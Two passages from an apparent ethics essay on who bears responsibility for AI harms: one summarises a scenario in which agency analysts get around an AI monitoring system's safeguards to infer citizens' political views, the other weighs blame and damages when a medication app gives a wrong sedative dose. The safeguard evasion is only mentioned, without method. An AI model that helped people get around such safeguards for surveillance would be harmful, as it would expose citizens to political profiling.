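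Percy and d'Avila Garcez give the best answer, arguing that holding users accountable need not shift blame away from developers. They imagine an agency that buys an AI system to find security threats in public messages. The agency gradually starts using it to monitor the whole population, and analysts learn to get around the safeguards and infer people's political views. The developer may know the model's limits, and the platform may notice the unusual use, but the analysts know what they are using the system for. If the companies alone were held responsible, the agency's officials would escape scrutiny, which would be worse for democracy than focusing a little too much on users.

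The daughter's carelessness doesn't make Kestrel's manager any less blameworthy for skipping the test, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them. Damages, however, are often a fixed sum, so assigning her more of the fault can reduce what the companies pay. Maitra and colleagues therefore have a stronger case about rules for dividing damages than about moral blame.

What a company asks its users to do also matters. Harbour can reasonably expect the daughter to call a pharmacist before giving her father a sedative, but not to work out for herself that the dose is wrong, since that was the question she had asked the app.
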